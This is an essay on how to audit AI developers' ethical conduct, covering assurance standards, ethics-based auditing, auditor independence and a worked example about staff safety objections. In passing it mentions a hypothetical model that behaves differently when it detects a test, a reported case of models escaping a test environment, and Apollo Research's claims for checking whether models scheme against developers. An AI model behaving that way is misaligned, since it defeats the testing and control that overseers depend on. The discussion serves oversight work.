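# Auditing the ethical conduct of AI developers, not only their paperwork

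## What an audit is and what AI developers have promised

In an audit, an independent party compares a subject with stated criteria and reports a conclusion to people who rely on it. In the familiar case, shareholders cannot go through a company's accounts themselves, so an outside accountant does it and signs an opinion. Auditing in artificial intelligence (AI) is young, and most of it concerns products. *Code & conduct* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the usual form as a test of an AI product for certain kinds of risk, such as whether hiring software favours some groups of applicants. The institute argues that auditors should also look at a company's processes and policies.

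Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many public promises about their conduct that auditors could examine. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of the policies and for halting development in eight. All twelve express some intention to accept oversight, though this is a weaker safeguard than oversight itself.

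Some of what AI developers have promised is now required by law. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Much is still voluntary. When OpenAI (2026) published a document to match the new legal requirements, it kept its older safety policy as the foundation and noted that the policy covers internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A public promise like this is an ethical commitment if applying it requires judgement.

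### The parts of an audit

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for professional accountants. Its *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), or ISAE 3000, sets out the general rules for examining things other than accounts. The IAASB calls such an examination an "assurance engagement".

Suppose a landlord tells the tenants of a forty-flat building that every smoke alarm works, and an independent inspector checks. The landlord is the *responsible party*, because the landlord has to maintain the alarms. The inspector is the *practitioner*, the IAASB's word for the auditor, and the tenants are the *intended users* of the inspector's report. The alarms are the *subject matter*. The *criteria* are the benchmarks for judging them, such as a rule that an alarm must sound within ten seconds of someone pressing the test button.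 Whatever the inspector gathers, such as test results, battery receipts and the caretaker's log, is *evidence*, and it must be adequate in both quantity and quality. The inspector then states a *conclusion* in a written report.

If the landlord tests the alarms and states that every one works, and the inspector checks that statement, the IAASB calls the job an attestation engagement. If the inspector tests the alarms instead, it is a direct engagement. The difference matters for AI developers because a company that reports on its own conduct chooses what goes into the report, and an auditor who checks only the report starts from that choice. The IAASB provides some protection by counting omissions as misstatements, so a statement can fail even if every line in it is true.

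An auditor should also turn some jobs down. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be suitable and available to the intended users, and the auditor must expect to get the evidence. If a client restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to be unable to give a conclusion, the auditor may not accept it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Evidence is the condition most in doubt when promises concern a company's private meetings. For instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside evaluators would get "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive.

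### Two levels of assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives its readers, and the IAASB defines two levels of it. For *limited* assurance, the inspector might ask the caretaker how he tests the alarms, read his log, press a few test buttons and write: "Nothing came to my attention to suggest that the alarms do not work." For *reasonable* assurance, the inspector would test a large sample on every floor, compare the log with the battery receipts, check whether the caretaker makes his monthly round, and write: "In my opinion, the alarms work." Accountants call these the negative and positive forms of a conclusion. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, explains in its guide *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* that the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to nil.

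Much of the extra work in reasonable assurance goes into checking controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch failures, such as a required sign-off before release. The auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that the company has put them in place, which takes more than asking the staff responsible. If the auditor plans to rely on a control, or cannot get sufficient evidence any other way, they must also test its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked in practice over a period. Limited assurance requires less work. The auditor considers how the company prepared its statement, looks where a serious misstatement is likely, and investigates further if they find signs of one.

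"Limited" covers a wide range of assurance. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, guidance from the country's standard-setters, puts the bottom of the range just above a level that is "clearly more than inconsequential" and the top just below reasonable assurance. A limited assurance report therefore has to summarise the work behind it, and readers should probably read that summary before the conclusion. If an auditor examines how a company treats staff who object and reports that "nothing came to our attention", the statement is useful evidence if the auditor read the e-mails and spoke to the objectors, but almost useless if the auditor read only the policy.

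### Three questions about a promise

People who ask whether a developer keeps its word may be asking any of three things:

- Does a policy exist?
- Did the company follow it?
- Did the company act as its values require?

Anyone with a web browser can start to check whether a policy exists. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, did so in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developer Z.ai. At Alibaba it found a code of ethics under which staff report to a compliance officer. OpenAI does well on this measure. OpenAI (2026) has published a Raising Concerns Policy that protects employees who raise AI safety issues and forbids retaliation, and it has run a line for anonymous reports since April 2024. Readers cannot learn from these documents what happened to anyone who reported a concern.

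To find out whether a company followed its policy, someone has to compare the policy with records. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it manages catastrophic risks. The history includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under the policy. Anthropic found several lapses, including a round of model evaluations that it finished three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay let its teams improve the tests. If that is right, the company broke its rule but served the rule's purpose, so a company can also act on the values behind a policy without following it. Anthropic was judging itself, though, and part of its remedy was to lengthen the interval to six months.

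The more worrying direction is the opposite one, and a hypothetical case shows it best. Imagine a developer that makes this promise:

> No model is released while a safety objection from staff is unanswered.

Suppose a developer promises in a policy to consider objections and sets up a form for submitting them. An engineer uses the form to report that the new model behaves differently when it detects that it is in a test, and that nobody has found out why. The next morning, a manager who has not opened the attached results replies, "Thank you, we have considered this," and closes the ticket, and the developer releases the model at noon.

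The company has the policy and followed it, since the log shows an objection, an answer and a release in the right order. But the promise was meant to let a safety worry hold up a release until someone had dealt with it, and nobody dealt with this one. The developer would pass a compliance audit, which checks whether a company followed explicit rules or written procedures, but it should fail a conduct audit, which checks whether the company's actual decisions fit its ethical commitments.

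Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the company's models escaped a test environment, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, which viewed messages, the executives ignored the warning and told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

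OpenAI already had its anonymous line by then, so a check that a channel existed would have found nothing wrong. It is harder to tell whether anyone broke a written procedure, because an e-mail to an executive may never enter the formal channel, and an auditor who sampled that channel's log would then miss it. According to the newspaper, the two employees did get a reply of sorts, so even the hypothetical promise above, read literally, might not have helped them.

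### Four kinds of promise

How much an ordinary compliance audit can establish depends on the kind of promise it tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, contains all four main kinds.

| Kind of promise | Anthropic's wording | What an auditor would examine | Can a compliance audit handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable pledge | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Publication dates | Yes |
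| Procedural pledge | "When we receive a report, we will promptly investigate" | Case files and their dates | Mostly, once someone has defined "promptly" |
| Candour pledge | "We intend for our Risk Reports to be direct, candid, and informative" | The published report beside what the company knew | Only in small part |
| Open-ended value statement | "Mitigating the risks from our models is a top priority for us" | Decisions in which safety competed with another goal | No |

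Measurable pledges are the easiest to audit. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives another example, although strictly the example is a claim about a system and not a promise. OpenAI has built a central tool for stopping models across its research computers, and it states that the tool "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". An auditor could order some halts and time them, but the timings would not show whether anyone at OpenAI would decide to intervene two days before a launch.

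A standard measure does not guarantee a useful audit either. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit that uses a standard test to compare hiring rates across demographic groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published one. The rules defined the covered tools narrowly and were easy to get around, and employers could keep using a tool even if it was found to be biased.

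Procedural pledges are also familiar to auditors, up to the point where the procedure relies on somebody's judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An auditor can confirm that the group made a recommendation and that the leadership ruled on it before release, but even a complete set of minutes would not show whether the risks were small enough.

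About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. It specifies that the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is a compliance audit, which suits the first two rows of the table.

Candour is harder to audit because the auditor has to know what the company left out. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, together with six reports from the previous six months. To judge whether those six reports were a candid account, an auditor would need to see the incidents that OpenAI looked at and did not publish. Anthropic's Risk Reports raise the same difficulty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the reports as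 a gain in transparency but adds that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic plans for outside reviewers to comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions, but it commits to this only when a report both covers a model above a high capability threshold and withholds important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in its governance structure, asks for a review.

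Value statements are the hardest promises to audit. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns begins, "Open communication and constructive debate are essential to OpenAI's culture", and it is hard to think of a single document that could prove this false. Anthropic's line about risk is similarly loose. "A top priority" allows for other top priorities, so almost any one decision would be consistent with it, though a long run of decisions that all put other priorities ahead of risk might not be. Academic work on ethics-based auditing tries to make such statements testable.

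Small differences in wording can move a promise from one row to another. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before certain large training runs continue, but it calls full safety cases, meaning rigorous arguments from evidence about risk, an "aspirational north star". Anthropic likewise says that the goals in its safety roadmap are not hard commitments. It would be unfair to fail a company for missing an aspiration, but publishing one should not earn the credit due to a pledge. Wording also changes over time, so an auditor has to find the text that was in force on the day of the decision. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

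The hypothetical promise about staff objections looks procedural. It sets a condition that must hold before a release, and a compliance auditor could test it with two lists of dates. It is stricter than Anthropic's real pledge to investigate reports, which concerns breaches of Anthropic's own policy and does not make a release wait for the result. But how to audit the promise depends on what "unanswered" means. If any reply counts as an answer, the promise is nearly as easy to check as a publication date, and the manager with the closed ticket kept it. But if an answer has to deal with the objection, the promise is an ethical commitment, and somebody has to judge whether the reply was good enough.

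## Turning an ethical commitment into criteria an auditor can test

An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a reply was good enough, and a specific rule provides one. If a smoke alarm must sound within ten seconds, the inspector knows what counts as a pass before entering the building and only has to measure. But suppose the landlord has promised to "keep tenants safe from fire", and a tenant starts charging six electric bicycles in the stairwell. The promise clearly covers the bicycles, but nobody had them in mind when the landlord made it, so the inspector has to work out what it requires. Perhaps the landlord should ban the chargers or pay for a fireproof cabinet, and two good inspectors might disagree about which.

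A rule fixes the answer in advance, whereas somebody has to apply a value to cases that nobody foresaw. The promise to keep tenants safe can cover the bicycles that the ten-second rule misses, but it leaves the landlord a lot of room to argue. AI developers constantly face unforeseen cases because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so it makes sense for them to commit to values as well as rules. The auditor has to make a commitment to a value testable without reducing it to the parts that are easy to test.

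### Five tests for criteria

ISAE 3000, the IAASB standard, requires suitable criteria, and ICAEW defines the five qualities that make them suitable:

- *Relevance*: the criteria lead to conclusions that help readers make decisions.
- *Completeness*: they leave out no relevant factor that could affect the conclusion.
- *Reliability*: similarly qualified auditors who use them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
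- *Neutrality*: they lead to conclusions free from bias.
- *Understandability*: they lead to conclusions that are clear.

The table applies these tests to a vague promise and to a very exact one.

| Test | "We act responsibly" | "Every objection gets a reply before release" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Passes, since readers want to know this | Weak, since a reply alone tells readers little about safety |
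| Completeness | Fails, because it names none of the factors to weigh | Fails, because it leaves out whether anyone dealt with the objection |
| Reliability | Fails, because two auditors could reach opposite conclusions | Passes, because both would read the same dates |
| Neutrality | Fails in practice, because the company can supply whatever meaning suits it | Doubtful, because it favours a company that sends quick, empty replies |
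| Understandability | Fails, because the words are easy but the conclusion could mean almost anything | Passes |

The basic trade-off in writing criteria for conduct is between reliability, where the vague promise does worst, and completeness, where the exact one does worst. Making a promise more exact helps auditors agree with one another, but what they agree on may not matter much to readers.

### Ethics-based auditing and its limits

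Academics study this problem under the name ethics-based auditing. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, define it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. It concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. The auditor can be a government body, a contractor or a special unit inside the company, as long as it works independently of day-to-day management.

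Mökander and Floridi think ethics provides a "playbook" and not an "answer sheet". They therefore don't try to codify it, and the auditor's job is to make sure that people have asked the right questions. This job is more modest than the one in ISAE 3000, which requires the auditor to reach a conclusion. An auditor doing it would still catch the manager who closed the engineer's ticket without opening the results, since he asked no questions, but might miss a manager who asked the right questions and ignored the answers.

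They also list 16 constraints on the method. Several of these concern AI systems and matter less in an audit of people, such as the difficulty of interpreting a model. Others carry over almost unchanged:

- People do not agree on high-level ethical principles, and values conflict.
- Simple explanations lose information.
- Those under audit may try to game it.
- Auditors may lack the access they need.
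- Nobody has settled who should audit whom.

Mökander and Floridi think that the conceptual problems, including conflicts between values, are hard to resolve and need continuous management. They add that imbalances of power may prevent anyone from correcting the flaws an audit reveals.

### AstraZeneca's audit

Mökander and Floridi then followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit (*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, 2022). They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

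AstraZeneca published its ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020 and wrote a compliance document to make them more concrete. This worked better for some principles than for others. Under "explainable and transparent", the company promises to document its algorithms appropriately, which an auditor can at least begin to check. Under "fair", it promises to "treat people and communities fairly and equitably", which mostly repeats the term it was meant to explain.

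An outside professional services firm carried out the audit in late 2021. It took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, although Mökander and Floridi call it relatively light-touch. The auditors examined AstraZeneca's overall governance of AI and then looked at selected projects in depth. They relied on interviews with managers and samples of documents, and ran no technical tests of AI models. This puzzled one employee, who said, "We are only talking about basic assumptions and the completeness of our documentation."

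Most of the difficulties had little to do with computer science. AstraZeneca, for example, struggled to say which systems its principles covered. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add red tape to methods they had used for years. The company listed examples instead of defining the term. The principles cover an automated test that sorts patients into different arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis.

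The examples helped staff, but they did not give AstraZeneca a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects for in-depth review. A frontier developer that could choose which releases an auditor looked at could easily hide a bad one.

Different parts of AstraZeneca also meant different things by "risk". Research staff thought first of patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Staff in some parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document when the audit took place, about a year after the principles came out. Where AstraZeneca had bought a system from a supplier, neither its staff nor the auditors could fully see the data behind it. If auditors hold only in-house work to the principles, a company may be tempted to outsource its most sensitive projects.

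The approaching audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures to show that they followed them. Some interviewees worried that the company was now working for the audit instead of for its purpose.

The study is good evidence of what an ethics-based audit involves day to day, but much weaker evidence that such audits improve conduct. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure the audit's effect on how AI systems behave, and they concede that a process audit like this one cannot establish how those systems will affect the world over time. AstraZeneca also paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the university handled the money and the researchers describe their work as independent.

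### What auditors measure when nobody tells them what to measure

AstraZeneca might have been unusual, but *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) covers a wider range of organisations. It draws on interviews with 34 people who audit AI ethics, at 23 organisations in seven countries. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, so the findings describe the field at an early stage. Nearly all of the work concerned private companies.

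The audits followed the usual stages of planning, performing and reporting, but the auditors concentrated on the technical principles that new regulation emphasised (bias, privacy and explainability) and neglected others. One internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or unfair, but said he abandoned the idea after doing some reading.

Few of the auditors interviewed had a clear idea of what a successful audit would look like, and some were surprised to be asked. They typically answered that they had completed the report, or that the client had adopted their recommendations. Almost all the reports were for the client's own use. Many doubted that they were doing "true" auditing, since they also worked as consultants to the same companies. Schiff and colleagues find that most outside auditors did not yet meet the ordinary standards of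 independence and open reporting, though they regard this as a stage in the field's growth rather than a failure.

These findings suggest that auditors with vague criteria tend to check whatever they can count. At an AI developer, they might check the number of objections staff filed and the average time to a reply. Both numbers could look excellent even if managers dismissed every objection without reading it.

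### Claims that evidence can refute

Another way to write criteria is to have the developer state its safety claims and an outside assessor try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes this design for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers to pursue goals nobody intended.

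Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which followed a day later, shows what such claims look like. The broad question is whether a developer can safely continue building its models, and Apollo splits it into four claims that the developer must be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
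- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about doing it, the company would notice.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), covers the same four areas.

Each claim needs different evidence. One recorded attempt is enough to refute the claim that the model never tried. The claim about tests is harder to refute, because an assessor would have to show that the tests were weak or run a better one that the model fails.

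Apollo's list largely keeps a developer from making only those claims it can defend, because the assessor decides what the developer has to be able to claim. If a developer cannot make one of the four claims, readers learn something from that claim's absence.

Apollo's claims are about how models behave, but the same method should work for a promise that managers will heed staff, since it requires only that a claim be specific enough for evidence to count against it.

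### The promise about objections as five claims

The hypothetical promise reads, "No model is released while a safety objection from staff is unanswered." The company has to decide what its terms cover before anyone can split the promise into claims. AstraZeneca's approach of listing examples is useful here, because people can agree on examples faster than on a definition of "safety objection". An e-mail warning an executive that the tests miss a dangerous behaviour would count, as would a code review comment that a safeguard does not work, but a complaint about the colour of a button would not. The company also has to decide whether contractors count as staff and whether giving a model to a few business partners counts as a release.

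With these points settled, the promise could become five claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| *Record.* The company recorded every safety objection that staff raised before the release, through any channel. | An e-mail, chat message or credible witness account of an objection that is missing from the record |
| *Reading.* Someone competent, with no personal stake in the release date, studied the objection and its evidence. | Attachments that nobody opened, or a reply written by the manager in charge of the launch |
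| *Reply.* The reply dealt with the main point and gave reasons that fit what the company knew. | A reply that skips the main point or contradicts the company's own test results |
| *Timing.* The people who approved the release had seen every objection and reply before they approved it. | A release that came before a reply, or approval papers that leave out an objection |
| *Freedom.* Staff could object, and dispute a reply, without pressure to keep quiet. | A message warning someone to drop an objection, or an objector who withdrew one out of fear |

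In the case of the engineer whose ticket a manager closed before the noon release, the claim about the record holds. The claim about reading is false because the manager never opened the results, and the claim about the reply is false because his one-line answer does not mention the engineer's point. An auditor can now fail the company and cite the two false claims as the reason.

The New York Times reported a written warning about monitoring from two OpenAI employees. Executives responded by discussing the schedule. OpenAI has not made this promise, but if that was their whole reply, it would not satisfy the same claim.

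Two of the claims go beyond the literal words of the promise, and a company could object that it never agreed to protect people who dispute a reply or to keep the launch manager away from the ticket. The argument for including both is that the promise would be nearly worthless without them. If managers can frighten people out of objecting, the company can keep its promise to answer every objection because nobody raises any. The company and the auditor should agree on the claims and publish them before the audit starts, so that neither can change them after seeing the evidence.

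Writing the claims also exposes problems in the promise itself. Read literally, the promise lets any employee delay any release for as long as a proper reply takes, even by objecting ten minutes beforehand or filing forty objections in order to stall it. A company might accept such delays, or it might set up a panel that can answer an urgent objection within a day. It should choose in advance, rather than discover the problem on launch morning and quietly decide that late objections don't count.

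The claims about the record and about freedom are also much easier to refute than to confirm. One lost e-mail shows that the record is incomplete, but no search can prove it complete. An auditor can only search hard, describe the search and state how much confidence it supports. The criteria should also specify how serious a lapse must be for the company to fail. A lost message about a trivial bug should probably go into the report as a minor lapse, while a lost warning about a dangerous model should be enough for the company to fail.

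### Does this turn ethics back into box-ticking?

One objection to exact criteria is that companies will learn to meet them to the letter while defeating their purpose, which is called creative compliance. Every claim in the table is open to this. Managers could relabel objections as "questions" to keep them out of the record. They could appoint a competent reader with no stake in the launch but give her only four minutes for each file. They could also reply to objections with a template that restates the objector's main point and adds "we accept this risk", which would count as a reply with reasons.

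There is some support for this worry. Mökander and Floridi cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and earlier research which found that checklists can reduce an audit to box-ticking. New York City's rules on hiring software, for example, were easy to get around because their definitions were narrow. But Mökander and Floridi also cite evidence that checklists help organisations spot risks and give more leverage to employees who raise them. An engineer has a stronger case if she can point to a written rule that someone must open her attachment than if she can only appeal to the company's values.

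The best reply to the critics is to use exact rules as a minimum and to add a standard of reasoned judgement on top. The rules would cover what a company has no good excuse for getting wrong. It must log every objection, somebody must open the evidence, and the reply must come before the release. Breaking one of these would count as a failure, but keeping them all would not earn a pass. For that, the auditor would have to answer a further question:

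> Would a competent safety researcher with no stake in the release, who knew what the company knew that day, accept that the reply dealt with the objection?

The researcher only has to accept that the company took the point seriously and had a real answer to it, even if she disagrees with the decision to release. The template that ends in "we accept this risk" would satisfy the minimum rules but fail this test, unless the company could explain why the risk was acceptable.

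AstraZeneca's auditors leaned towards this kind of judgement. They asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system is fair, and followed up on the answers rather than recording yes or no against a checklist. Mökander and Floridi found that the audit was most fruitful when auditors and in-house experts argued over how to measure something. They also separate compliance assurance, which compares a system with fixed requirements, from risk assurance, which uses open questions to examine how it works. They recommend uniform procedures across a company for compliance but local ones for risk. An AI developer could similarly apply the same minimum rules to every team, while the auditor asked a team that tests for biological weapons risk different further questions from a team that builds a coding assistant.

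But two auditors using their judgement may disagree, which is the problem the exact criteria were supposed to solve. A fairly simple way to measure this is to have two auditors separately grade the same twenty replies as adequate or inadequate, then compare their grades. If they agree on eighteen, the standard is probably reliable enough to use. If they agree on ten, they may be agreeing no more often than they would by chance, and they need more worked examples before they grade anything that matters.

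It is also unclear how well a combination of minimum rules and auditors' judgement would work if a company tried to deceive its auditors. AstraZeneca had asked for its audit and mostly wanted to learn from it, and its auditors asked open questions as part of a collaboration. Executives who want to protect a product launch might prepare smooth answers to such questions as easily as they fill in forms. Even so, the combination seems clearly better than either rules or judgement alone, because a company would have to fake both its records and its reasoning, and make the two consistent.

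### When reasonable people disagree about the value

Careful drafting cannot settle every dispute. For example, an engineer might object to releasing a model that is very good at finding software flaws because criminals will use it to attack hospitals. Her manager might reply that hospitals will use it to fix their systems, and that every month of delay leaves them exposed. Both have read the same test results and expect about the same number of attacks, but they disagree about how much harm is worth accepting for how much protection.

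Mökander and Floridi note that AstraZeneca often cannot "err on the safe side" when it develops new treatments, because excessive caution can delay procedures that might save lives. In their earlier paper, they call the choice between incompatible ideas of fairness or justice "a fundamentally political question". They think an audit can help people reach answers that are imperfect but publicly defensible.

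An auditor has no special authority to decide between the engineer and the manager, but can start by checking whether their dispute is really about values. Many arguments that sound moral depend on a testable fact, such as whether a safeguard works. The auditor can then hold the company to the value it announced. If it promised to put safety before a release date, the manager can argue for releasing now because it is safer for hospitals, but not because a competitor is about to launch.

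An auditor can also check whether a company's reasons are consistent over time, since a company with good writers can easily make a single decision "publicly defensible". If the company released one model quickly, saying that delay would hurt defenders, and then held back another for months when its release would have helped defenders but cost the company money, the reason it gave the first time was probably not the real one.

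The auditor should report any remaining disagreement instead of averaging it into a single finding. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. The letter is about assessing AI risks and company practices, but the same approach suits a dispute over values. An auditor could write that the company dealt with the engineer's objection properly, that one member of the audit team would have delayed the release and two would not, and that they differ over how to weigh attacks on hospitals against slower repairs.

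## Choosing the auditor and deciding who pays

A standard that relies on judgement leaves auditors room to be lenient, and a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Suppose the developer that promised to answer staff objections before every release interviews two audit firms. One wants to read managers' messages and talk to the engineers who objected. The other thinks the policy and the ticket log will be enough, and quotes half the price. The developer hires the cheaper firm. It will probably get a more favourable report, even though no one was bribed and the firm may sincerely believe in its method.

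The firm that lost the job will ask to see less if it wants to win the next one. Companies also talk to each other, so a reputation for leniency can bring in work from other clients.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a conflict of interest in financial accounting, food safety, timber and carbon offsets. In each market, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. The researchers knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they designed one and tested it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

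### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and files a report with the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said in interviews that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

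The study covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- *Assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
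- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges, which do not audit plants of this kind themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Incentive pay.* In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

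Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in the band. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

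Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. For dust, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, where back-checks found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found an improvement when they compared the same firm's reports under each. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

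About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, since the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

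The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that incentive pay helped by itself. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, a plant can still pay them on the side for a good report. Auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose whom to hire, even when someone checks the work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the readings. The old three-year limit had not been enough, presumably because an auditor who has to leave one plant still needs another to hire it.

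### When no meter gives the true reading

Assigning auditors and paying them centrally can be applied to audits of ethical conduct with little difficulty. An auditor who did not have to win the job from the developer, and cannot lose the fee by annoying it, has less reason to accept a one-line reply as an answer to an engineer's objection. This is true even if no one can measure the quality of the reply.

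Back-checks are harder to copy. The colleges in Gujarat could take another sample from the same chimney, but no instrument can measure whether a manager dealt with an engineer's point. Some parts of the promise about objections can be checked almost as objectively as emissions. Server logs can record whether and when anyone opened the engineer's attachment, so another auditor could re-check these facts in a random fifth of the files. That auditor could also grade the replies in those files separately, but agreement would be weaker evidence than it was in Gujarat, because two auditors from the same small field may have the same blind spots.

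Incentive pay would probably do harm. Gujarat's auditors earned their bonus by matching a physical measurement. If conduct auditors earned one by matching a colleague's opinion, they would be safest writing what they expected the colleague to write, and anyone who spotted a problem that most auditors miss would lose money by reporting it. A flat fee seems better. If a lawsuit or leak later revealed an ignored warning, the overseer could still go back to the old audit and find out whether the auditor had seen the warning.

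Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a few dozen audit firms, whereas METR counted only twelve companies with a published policy on severe AI risks. An auditor assigned to one of these companies would probably be assigned to it again within a few years, and might hope to work there one day. Random assignment would therefore discourage leniency less than it did in Gujarat.

### How financial audit polices its auditors

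Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which kept this arrangement but limited it. The board's audit committee now hires the auditor, rather than the company's managers. An audit firm may not sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to a company it audits, because it would be checking its own work and would have more income to lose if it displeased the company. Most AI ethics auditors would find this rule hard to follow, since many of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed also consulted for the companies they audited.

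The lead partner on an audit must also hand over to a colleague after five years. This rule addresses familiarity, which can bias an auditor even when no money is at stake and is also a risk for assessors who work inside AI companies. The audit firm can stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms too, but the proposal failed.

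The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the largest audit firms every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits for cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence, which the PCAOB calls Part I.A deficiencies.

In the latest inspections, which examined parts of 780 audits in 2025, 23% had such a deficiency, down from 38% the year before (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate was 8% at the Big Four firms, but 58% at firms outside the United States that belong to no global network.

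Ho and Flook (2026) point out in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the PCAOB picks audits largely by risk, so the rate for all audits is probably lower than these figures. An audit can also fall short because the auditor gathered too little evidence, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. Still, about one in four of the inspected audits fell short, although financial auditors have detailed standards, licences and a century of practice. The first audits of ethical conduct are unlikely to do better.

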